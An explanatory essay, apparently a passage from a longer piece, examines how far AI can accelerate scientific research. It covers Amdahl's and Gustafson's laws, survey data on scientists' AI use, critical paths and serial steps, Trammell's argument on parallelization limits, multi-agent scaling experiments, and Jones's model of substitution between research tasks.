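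The formula overstates the speedup in such a case because it counts all slow work as part of the job, including the extra time that reviews take only because AI wrote the code. That extra time belongs only in the denominator, since a programmer working without AI would not have caused it. If coding and review each took half the original time, and AI made coding 100 times faster but reviews 50% longer, the speedup would be 1/(0.75 + 0.005), or 1.32, compared with the 1.98 that Amdahl's law gives when reviews take as long as before.

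Liang offers a theoretical reason to expect human work to grow in proportion to AI's. In Liang's model, a fixed share of the decisions in any task are novel, meaning that the AI system cannot predict them. A person has to make these decisions and also check and correct all the work. Doubling the size of a task therefore doubles the human effort, so H rises in proportion to G. Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found human effort almost exactly proportional to task size for every kind of agent, although a more capable agent cut the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36 with the same share of novel decisions.

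These results come from simulations, and the assumptions already imply the proportionality, as Liang acknowledges. The model is more useful for distinguishing two kinds of growth. AI can do routine work that a computer can check with hardly any human effort, so people can have as much of it done as they like, but each piece of new work requires more human judgement. Liang therefore accepts Gustafson's reply only as "exploitation scaling, not exploration scaling", meaning that people will get through more routine problems in the same time but won't reach new ideas any faster.

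Liang allows for exceptions. If an agent could learn during a task, as people do, the share of novel decisions would fall as the task went on, and human effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. AI might also explore on its own where it can verify its results formally, as in mathematics. AI has solved famous open problems there, so it is not limited to routine work. In mathematics, at least, how easily a result can be checked seems to matter more to what AI can do than how new the result is.

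### What 637 scientists reported

If ideas now multiply faster than experiments, scientists should see untested ideas piling up. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues asked 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain whether this was happening. The researchers also studied about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model, and an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They come mainly from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, and Imas is one of the two economists whose argument Amodei was repeating.

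About 47% of the scientists used AI every day and another 31% every week. Around three-quarters said that it saved them time, an average of 6.9 hours a week, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that this average covers only those who had a net saving. If the others saved nothing, the average for the whole group would be about five hours. Even saving seven hours of a 40-hour week is a speedup of only about 1.2, far below the hundredfold acceleration in the table above.

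The scientists behaved as Gustafson would have predicted. DeepTech reports that nearly 30% of the saved time went into producing more research and about a fifth into harder problems. Another fifth went into running experiments and collecting data, so the slow work grew as well. More than 80% of the scientists thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years.

The answers about bottlenecks give the reply less support. Codreanu and colleagues found that 41% of the scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than three years earlier, while about 25% had a smaller one. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments, over the past two years. Asked what held them back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, as did 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering. This was the most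 common answer, but about three-quarters of the scientists named something else.

A backlog grows when ideas arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. In an example from DeepTech, a group produces ten promising candidates a month and can test eight. AI then raises the number of candidates to 100 a month, but testing rises only to ten. The group has ten times as many candidates but tests only a quarter more, and its backlog grows by 90 a month instead of two.

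This group would score highly under Gustafson's formula, because its thinking has grown tenfold and its slow work by only a quarter. But most of the new ideas are still waiting to be tested. The group gains only if a longer list helps it choose better experiments, and the survey does not show whether it does. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses, but suspects many are worth considering. Codreanu also hopes AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. The quarter of scientists whose backlogs shrank may include some who already sort or test ideas faster.

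The scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. They were also recalling changes over two or three years, during which funding, staff and equipment may have changed too. The gap between 41% and 25% is wide enough to suggest that ideas are outpacing tests in many laboratories, but the survey doesn't show that AI caused all of it.

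Checking AI's output is another kind of slow work that grows with the amount of thinking. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. How long a check takes depends on the field. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and try it in a living system to learn whether it works, so the check is itself an experiment. Accordingly, researchers in health and life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking, Gamble writes.

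### More work and more discovery

Even where the amount of thinking increases and the amount of slow work does not, doing a hundred times as much work won't necessarily lead to a hundred times as much discovery. The same was true of the Sandia team's finer grids, and the gap may be larger in research because scientists presumably try their most promising ideas first.

Suppose a project's value is proportional to the amount of thinking raised to the power 0.3, an exponent chosen only for illustration. A project with a hundred times the thinking is then about four times as valuable (100^0.3 ≈ 4), so a scaled speedup of 50.5 corresponds to a fourfold gain in value.

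It also changes how far scientists should enlarge a project. If the slow work stays the same and value rises as G to the power a, then the value produced per unit of time is

G^a / (s + G(1 − s)/N).

Enlarging the project adds value but delays the next one. The expression is largest when

G = N × (a/(1 − a)) × (s/(1 − s)).

The table again uses s = 0.5 and N = 100, and sets the value per year before AI at 1. If the project stayed at its old size, the value per year would be 1.98.

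| Exponent a | Value per year if thinking grows 100-fold | Best growth of thinking | Value per year at the best growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 11-fold | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 43-fold | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 100-fold | 10.0 |

Gustafson's hundredfold growth is the best choice only in the bottom row. With an exponent of 0.1, it is worse than not enlarging the project at all, because the scientists spend half the year on thinking that adds little. But in every row the best amount of growth gives more than Amdahl's ceiling of 2, so a weaker form of the reply holds. Growing the project by the best amount also removes the ceiling. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, each further tenfold increase in AI speed roughly doubles the value per year.

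That last result depends on more thinking always adding something. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) defines the "value-scalable fraction" as the share of a job for which extra computing keeps improving the result. Lu's question is how much of a computer chip to devote to specialised circuits, but the term is useful for science too, because work can be perfectly parallel without being value-scalable.

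Lu's main example comes from computer graphics. One way to draw realistic light is to trace many random paths through a scene and average them. More paths improve the picture, but once a neural network can clean up an image made from only a few, further paths add little, even though a chip can still easily compute them in parallel. Similarly, a thousand AI systems could propose explanations for one puzzling measurement in parallel, but most would probably repeat what the first few dozen had proposed. If more thinking about a single experiment stops producing new ideas in this way, the speedup is limited again.

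Anthropic's trial is the most direct evidence on whether attempting more research leads to more results. After six months, the social scientists with access to Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. AI may speed up the start of a project while later steps hold it back, or the extra papers may not have been finished yet, since six months is a short time to complete a study. The difference in AI use was also modest, with 42% of the treated group using AI for analysis against 35% of the control group. The trial therefore supports the claim that people attempt more when thinking takes less effort, but it does not establish how much they will discover.

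Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. But early adopters may already have been more productive, a problem that a randomised trial avoids.

The value also depends on which work scientists choose to do more of. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimated that it takes only 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. Shares of sessions and shares of time are not strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that research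 is growing most where AI is easiest to use. Gemini's records show a similar pattern, with quantitative analysis and modelling making up about 42% of research interactions.

The same pull may affect the choice of subject. More than 60% of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said AI had broadened research or made it more ambitious. Yet nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and fewer than 30% had become more willing to take on risky ones. AI is best suited to problems with plentiful data and clear tests. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who use AI tools gain influence, while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. If many scientists expand their projects in the same direction, each adds less to what the others have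 found.

### The same wait for a larger job

Gustafson's speedup of 50.5 means that the project is 50.5 times larger but takes as long as the original did before AI. That is fine for an engineer with a night to spare or an astronomer compiling a catalogue of galaxies. But a patient waiting for a treatment would be better off with the original project finished in half the time than with a far more thorough one that ends on the original date.

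Enlarging a project doesn't shorten it, so the reply based on Gustafson's law doesn't support forecasts of how soon a particular result will arrive. For example, Hassabis has suggested that designing a drug could take months instead of ten years, but that would require the slow steps to become shorter or fewer.

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years concerns the amount of progress, which larger projects could help to increase. It requires roughly ten times as much value per year. In the half-slow example, with AI that thinks 100 times faster, scientists reach that figure if value rises as the square root of the amount of thinking and each project needs no more laboratory work than before. If the exponent is 0.3 instead, they get less than half of that. Amodei cautioned in May 2026 that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did, and that a system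 under unusual strain may behave in strange ways. In research, ideas could then multiply for years before laboratories, reviewers and funders have grown enough to use them.

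## Waiting, sequence and work done side by side

Amdahl's law adds up the times of the steps, which is right for a program that alternates between serial and parallel work. But researchers often do several things at once. Suppose a team spends eight months breeding a strain of mice and three months reading the literature. It then runs a four-month experiment that needs both, and spends three more months on analysis and writing. The steps add up to 18 months, but the project takes 15, because the team reads while the mice breed.

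If AI made the reading, analysis and writing instant, the project would take 12 months instead of 15, a speedup of 1.25. Adding up the steps would overstate the speedup as 1.5, because it would put the original length at 18 months. Making the reading instant saves no time, since the reading wasn't delaying the project.

The breeding, the experiment and the analysis make up the project's critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Speeding up a step shortens the project only if the step is on that path, and only until another path becomes the longest. If the team could breed its mice in one month instead of eight, the project would be five months shorter, not seven, because the team would then be waiting for the reading.

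Programmers use the same idea. According to OpenCilk's *Parallelism*, a glossary entry from a toolkit for parallel programming, the largest possible speedup on any number of processors is the ratio of work to span. Work is the time all the steps would take one after another, and span is the length of the critical path. For the mouse project the ratio is 18/15, so extra staff could make it at most 1.2 times as fast as one person doing every step in turn. Amdahl's ceiling is the special case in which a share s of the job must be done in sequence and the rest can be divided without limit. If the total work is 1, the span is s and the ratio is 1/s.

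The rule also holds for teams of AI agents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains an agent to hand parts of a research question to subagents, and counts only the longest branch when it measures how efficiently the agent delegates. If one subagent needs 40 steps and nine others need five each, adding another subagent will not shorten the wait unless it takes over some of the 40 steps.

### Four meanings of "serial"

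People call a research step serial for at least four reasons, which have different remedies.

| Why the step holds up the work | Example | Does money help? | Do more copies of an AI help? | Does faster thinking help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a fixed duration | A mouse ageing | No | No | No |
| It needs another step's result | Choosing the next experiment | Only by paying to start several possible next steps early | Only by preparing those steps | Yes, if the missing result is a thought |
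| Capacity is short | A queue for a microscope | Yes | Only if thinkers are in short supply | No, and the queue may grow |
| AI cannot yet do it | Noticing a residue in a dish | Only by paying people to do it | No | No, the AI has to become more capable |

An unaccelerated share taken from a project's diary lumps all four together. A 30% share might limit a field for decades or disappear once somebody buys a second microscope.

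In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a 2024 essay prompted by Amodei's forecast, McCarty writes that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under the best conditions and human cells about once a day, while Alzheimer's disease develops over several decades. A single cell needs 30 doublings to become a billion, which takes *E. coli* ten hours and human cells a month, regardless of the researcher's intelligence.

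Even so, scientists have some choice about how long they wait. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, so one cell would become a billion in under five hours. Starting with a thousand cells instead of one saves ten doublings. McCarty also suggests giving *E. coli* a smaller genome, which it could copy faster, or copying genes without any organism, and estimates that such changes could take a day or two off many experiments. The wait is fixed for a given method, but another method may answer the same question sooner. There is less room for this with Alzheimer's, because researchers want to study its slow development.

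Cloning DNA, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Researchers copy the DNA, paste it into loops and then insert the loops into living cells, and each step takes from several hours to a day. The steps must happen in this order because each one uses the physical product of the step before. In other cases, only missing information holds up the next step. A chemist may have every ingredient for the next experiment and lack only the result needed to decide which one to run.

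Money does little to speed up either kind of sequence. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how anyone could tell that a crash programme would be enough to build human-level AI, describes such a programme as trading money for time. This works well when researchers can attack sub-problems in parallel and badly when they must solve them in order. Faster thinking helps when the missing result is itself a thought, as in Liang's chain of reasoning, but more thinkers may not. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues similarly that in machine learning, many reasoning and decision-making problems need more computation done in sequence, because extra parallel computation is not enough.

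A shortage of capacity can look like a fixed duration. McCarty reports a Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping every connection in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and cost $10 billion. Nothing about brain tissue requires a 17-year wait, so most of that time presumably reflects how much equipment and staff the project could afford. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, hopes to do the job for under $100 million. High prices also restrict capacity. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a base in 2000 to $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. At that price, the 3,000-base gene for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300. If an AI system proposes a hundred times as many proteins, testing them all costs more, and the queue grows unless somebody pays for more tests.

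In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent ran a research programme for several weeks and spent about 90% of that time waiting in a queue for computers or training models. An agent that thought instantly would have saved at most a tenth of the time, a speedup of 1.11. More computers would have shortened the queue but not an individual training run. The people who set up the programme also caused some of the waiting by allowing the agent only one job at a time.

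To illustrate the steps that AI cannot yet do, McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch that, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there. A thousand copies of a system that cannot see the film would all miss it. This kind of limit is the most likely to have eased since 2024, because a single more capable model can remove it everywhere at once.

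### Fewer rounds and more results

Much research proceeds in rounds, with researchers using each result to choose the next experiment. Suppose a project needs five rounds, each with one month of thinking and a six-month experiment, for a total of 35 months. If the thinking took no time, the project would take 30 months, a speedup of 1.17. To speed it up further without faster experiments, the team would need fewer rounds.

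One way to shorten a project is to start later experiments before the earlier results are in. Suppose each experiment takes six months and can turn out in nine ways, each calling for a different next experiment. The team can run the current experiment and its nine possible successors at the same time. After six months it learns which successor it needed and already has the result, so by running ten experiments it has finished two rounds in the time of one. A five-round project then takes three batches, or 18 months if thinking takes no time.

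| Experiments at once | Batches | Months | Speedup | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 1.17 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 18 | 1.94 | 21 |
| 91 | 2 | 12 | 2.92 | 101 |
| 7,381 | 1 | 6 | 5.83 | 7,381 |

Covering three rounds at once takes 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 experiments. Each further round multiplies the number by about nine but saves only one more round of waiting, so this kind of branching is likely to save a round or two rather than most of the wait. A team that can predict results needs fewer experiments. If it could rule out six of the nine outcomes in advance, four experiments would cover two rounds.

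Faster thinking helps more here than the speedup of 1.17 suggests. A lone scientist who needs a month to design each experiment would spend ten months preparing each batch of ten, and the project would take 39 months, longer than doing one experiment at a time. Branching also needs laboratory space. A laboratory with room for two experiments at once would need 30 months to run a batch of ten. Branching also works only when the next experiment is held up by missing information. If the next experiment uses the offspring of the current experiment's mice, nobody can start it early.

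Extra resources can also be used to run more projects. A hundred such projects side by side produce a hundred results every 35 months instead of one, so throughput rises a hundredfold. Latency, the time to the first result, is still 35 months. It would fall only if the projects were different attempts at the same question and some happened to need fewer rounds.

### Trammell's limit on research done at once

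In July 2026 Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most forecasts of AI-driven growth leave this problem out. A factory owner who doubles all the inputs can at least make everything twice, but Trammell points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. A second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

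Economists' standard models include diminishing returns to research effort. In a common version, the speed of progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort and λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. The formula has no upper limit, so it implies that enough researchers could make any discovery arbitrarily soon.

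Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel, but someone would have to build it first.

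Trammell therefore adds a separate input, parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people or machines divide research, do it at the same time and recombine it. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the technology for using it. In its simplest form,

effective research = min(R, P),

where P is the largest amount of effort that current methods can use at once. If P is a hundred times today's effort and λ is 0.5, progress can go ten times as fast, and a millionfold increase in researchers adds nothing more. Trammell thinks P has usually kept ahead of R in the past, which would explain why the models could ignore it. Automation could change that by making R grow extremely fast.

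AI research has two such limits. The first is serial depth. A training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each run. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. They also can't avoid these limits by trying every possibility at once. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

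The argument matters most for what economists call an intelligence explosion. If AI does all AI research, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or fades usually depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Trammell adds the growth of parallelization technology. If this technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual result holds. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs grow, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

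Some invented numbers show how much the cases differ. Suppose each doubling of algorithm quality doubles the number of AI researchers, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the first takes a year.

| Parallelization technology | Growth in usable research per doubling | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with researchers | 2-fold | 25% less than the last | 45 months |
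| Lags behind researchers | 1.6-fold | 6% less than the last | 91 months |
| Only sustains steady growth | 1.5-fold | Same as the last | 120 months |

On this view, past growth rates alone can't settle the question. If algorithm quality had grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, the loop would not explode in Trammell's model either. If it has grown faster, as many forecasters believe, the outcome still depends on how fast parallelization technology can improve, which hardly anyone has measured.

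Research can raise P, and AI researchers can do that research, although the same limits apply to them. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. However, today's copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr, but expects developers to be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, which requires no extra researchers. Trammell concludes that limits on parallel work will not necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion, but they help determine whether and when one happens.

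### What happens when people add agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how far each group gets. This would show when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. Trammell suggests using the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. People already compete at this, and METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 when humans do the work. In the underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell also suggests checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of one another. Researchers could have found independent improvements simultaneously, but improvements that build on one another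 probably had to come in sequence.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared agents working alone with teams whose members communicate. Depending on the task, 20 lone agents achieved 60 to 94% of the improvement that about 100 would bring. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the teams' score by 1.27% and the lone agents' score by 0.64%. With 100 agents available, the best arrangement was several medium-sized teams, which did better than 100 lone agents or one large team.

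*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) came closer to Trammell's design by varying the number of agents over fixed periods. The agents, each with its own graphics processor, entered 30 past machine-learning competitions. Their scores are roughly the percentage of human entrants they beat, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
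|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents working side by side reached in three hours the score that one agent reached in 24. Doubling their number added only 0.6 points, while giving the four agents 72 hours instead of 24 added 5.3. The difficulty of improving high scores, which Trammell warns can confuse such comparisons, therefore can't fully explain the small gain from doubling. Eight agents that shared nothing scored about the same as a single agent, and almost 11 points below the eight that shared. That gap directly measures the benefit of better parallelization technology.

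Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula that closely matches their results. They chose its form so that the score approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, whatever the time allowed. The formula therefore implies that enough agents could score close to 100 in ten minutes, although training a single model for these competitions can take hours. Trammell objects to this assumption, and it can't be tested with runs of only one to eight agents.

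The results on training small language models also depend more on how agents are organised than on how many there are. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that, for the same total cost, four separate agents beat one on three of four tasks, but not on training small language models. Agents of every kind stalled as their records of past attempts grew, because they made ever smaller changes. When a team of four periodically discarded everything except its best solution, it improved again on all four tasks. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams, one each for the model's architecture, training schedule and optimiser, needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles that shared their experience also did better than agents exploring independently, writing programs for graphics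 processors that took 1.9 to 27.5% less time to run.

Coordination takes time. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gave a single agent and an organisation of up to eight hired agents equal time to research a question. The organisation did better with 5, 10 or 20 minutes but worse with three, because planning and hiring used up too much of it. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32 and found that the computing cost per agent was lowest at around eight. The number of possible pairs of agents grows from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32. Sending most communication through a coordinator kept quality and cost competitive but slowed the work, presumably because agents had to wait for the coordinator.

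Where each step depends on the last, a team can do worse than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. The best teams did 80.8% better at financial analysis, which divides easily, but every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse at planning tasks with steps in a strict order. Even when work can run in parallel, doing so helps only if the agent can manage it. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents could launch several training runs at once, but they spent so much time on coordination failures that their results were worse than with one run at a time.

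Physical experiments show a similar shortfall. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) paired each coding agent with a real two-armed robot and had the agents work out how to push a T-shaped block into place. Going from one pair to eight cut the time to success from about five hours to two, a speedup of 2.5. Under Amdahl's law, that would mean an unaccelerated share of 31% and a maximum speedup of 3.2. But part of the lost time came from coordination, which grows with the team. In a larger fleet, agents spent more time summarising one another's work and each robot stood idle for longer, so adding more robots might not achieve even that maximum.

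## How far one research step can make up for another

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research only if each result still needs the same amount of every step. A computer program has to run all its instructions, but researchers can often do more of one step and less of another. Suppose an agronomist tests a fertiliser on 40 plots, because plots differ and a clear answer requires averaging over many of them. If a better statistical model of old soil records explains half of the variance between plots, 20 plots will give the same precision. The other 20 were worth planting only while analysis was expensive.

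In online debates about AI, people often object that Amdahl's law puts the cap on speedup too low. Researchers settled on their current mix of thinking and slow work when thinking cost more, the argument goes, so as thinking becomes cheap they can use more of it and less of the slow work. This substitution has limits, since no statistical model would let an agronomist skip the growing season. How far the cap rises depends on how well one step can make up for another, which economists describe with a single number, the elasticity of substitution.

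### Amdahl's law as an average

Amdahl's law is a formula for averaging speeds. If the steps of a job took shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the old time, and become x₁, x₂ and so on times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + …).

Mathematicians call this a weighted harmonic mean. It becomes Amdahl's formula when some steps stay at speed 1 and the rest become N times as fast. A driver who travels 60 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour and returns at 30 averages 40, not 45, because the return takes twice as long. Slow steps lower a project's overall speed for the same reason.

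Gustafson's formula, s' + N(1 − s'), is an arithmetic mean of the same speeds, weighted by their shares of the new running time. The driver spends one hour at 60 and two hours at 30, so the mean weighted by time is again 40.

The choice of mean matters more when it describes how research inputs combine. Suppose two equally important inputs, such as ideas and experiments, both start at 1, and then the supply of ideas grows.

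| Ideas | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Without limit | No limit | No limit | 2 | 1 |

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, compared three ways of averaging research inputs in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and summed up the comparison as "Bottlenecks kill infinities". If research output is the arithmetic mean of ideas and experiments, extra ideas fully make up for a lack of experiments. If it is the geometric mean, the square root of their product, extra ideas help less and less but never stop helping. If it is the harmonic mean and the two inputs start out equal, infinitely many ideas only double the output.

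### Research as many tasks

Jones had set out the full model in September 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). It starts from some outcome that people want to improve, such as survival from a certain cancer or the quality of a piece of software. Research on that outcome consists of many tasks. The rate of progress depends on how much of each task gets done, through a mean that can take any of the forms in the table:

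rate of progress is proportional to (average of r^θ)^(1/θ),

where r is the output of a task. The complementarity parameter θ says how badly a weak task holds back the whole. Setting θ = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, θ = 0 the geometric mean (as a limit) and θ = −1 the harmonic mean. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest task counts. Jones assumes that θ is negative, so some bottleneck always exists.

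People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. "Machines" includes AI, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. The laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and prices as given, and divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. When one task becomes cheaper, the laboratory can do more of it and still have money left over for the others.

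To compare Jones's result with Amdahl's law, let s be the share of spending that originally went on tasks that do not improve, and let the other tasks become N times as productive. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

[s + (1 − s)/N^b]^(1/b) in reverse, that is, 1 / [s + (1 − s)/N^b]^(1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1).

As N grows without limit, this approaches

ceiling = s^−(1 − 1/θ).

At θ = −1 the ceiling is 1/s². A field that spends half its money on tasks that do not improve could go at most four times as fast, rather than twice as fast under Amdahl's law. The exponent shrinks as θ falls, and the ceiling approaches Amdahl's 1/s as θ goes to minus infinity.

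### What moving the budget changes

Jones also describes Amdahl's law as the case θ = −1, which seems to conflict with a ceiling of 1/s². The two statements make different assumptions about the budget. If every task keeps the money it had before, progress rises by a factor of

[s + (1 − s)N^θ]^(1/θ),

and at θ = −1 this is exactly Amdahl's formula. The higher ceiling comes from letting the laboratory move its money.

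Suppose a laboratory spends $200,000 a year on people and $100,000 on machines, and the machines become 100 times as productive. The table compares the results of keeping that budget split and of changing it. The last row is for a laboratory that needs human work and machine work in fixed proportions, so extra machine work is useless without more human work.

| | Spent on people | Spent on machines | Human work | Machine work | Progress |
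|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $200,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = −1, budget stays | $200,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.49 |
| θ = −1, budget moves | $286,000 | $14,000 | 1.43 | 14.3 | 2.04 |
| Fixed proportions, budget moves | $298,500 | $1,500 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

Two of the laboratories reach Amdahl's figure of 1.49, for different reasons. The laboratory with fixed proportions needs as much human work per unit of progress as before, and its gain comes entirely from hiring more people with the money saved on machines. The laboratory that keeps its budget split unchanged does no more human work than before, but needs a third less of it per unit of progress because machine work partly replaces it. The laboratory that shifts its budget at θ = −1 gains in both ways.

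A computer program is like the laboratory with fixed proportions. It must run all of its instructions, so finishing the parallel steps faster only lets the serial steps start sooner. Assuming that every research result requires the same amount of each step therefore means setting the substitution parameter θ to minus infinity.

The next table gives the ceilings for other values of θ.

| θ | s = 50%, budget stays | s = 50%, budget moves | s = 10%, budget stays | s = 10%, budget moves |
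|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| −2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 32 |
| −5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Minus infinity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Moving the budget to the slow tasks multiplies the ceiling by 1/s in every row. Once the fast tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the slow tasks instead of a share s, so it can do 1/s times as much slow work. The rest of the gain comes from needing less slow work per result. At θ = −1 and s = 50%, the laboratory does twice as much slow work and makes four times as much progress, so each result takes half as much slow work as before, as with the agronomist's 20 plots.

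All this assumes that twice the money buys twice the slow work, which is untrue of steps with a fixed duration, such as waiting for a mouse to age. Shares of spending can also differ widely from shares of time. Waiting three months for cells to grow may take up a twelfth of a three-year project but hardly any of its budget, so Jones's s, which is a share of spending, cannot be calculated from how long each step took.

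Prices may also change. Jones assumes that research doesn't affect them because it is only about 3% of the economy. That seems reasonable for office space or electricity, but if every biology laboratory tried to hire experimentalists in the same year, their wages would probably rise, and the money saved on thinking would buy less extra laboratory work. If it bought none, the ceiling would be the same as if no money had moved between steps.

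### Breadth and depth

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in official figures for the United States and other rich countries, so Jones takes one-third as the share spent on machines and other non-labour inputs. The table shows Jones's main cases at θ = −1 alongside the ceiling from Amdahl's law. The last row is an additional case calculated with the same formula.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share left, s | Amdahl's 1/s | Jones's 1/s² |
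|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour third | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| The whole non-labour third | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| The whole third and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| The whole third and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |
| Half of the third and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 4.3 | 18 |

Jones's figure of 2.25 is the gain from perfect machines that do only what machines do now. But much of the non-labour third is spent on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI covers only half of that third, infinite intelligence would raise the rate of progress by 44%. Both calculations assume that people still do all the thinking they do today, so neither describes an AI system that takes over the work of scientists.

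The cases with 25% and 90% of human tasks describe such a system, and they differ enormously. The multiple of 225 assumes that telescopes, centrifuges and buildings become infinitely productive too. If half of the non-labour spending stays only as productive as it is now, the multiple drops to 18, because instruments and materials then make up most of what is left. Jones acknowledges that such multiples would be harder to reach if AI did only some of the machine tasks.

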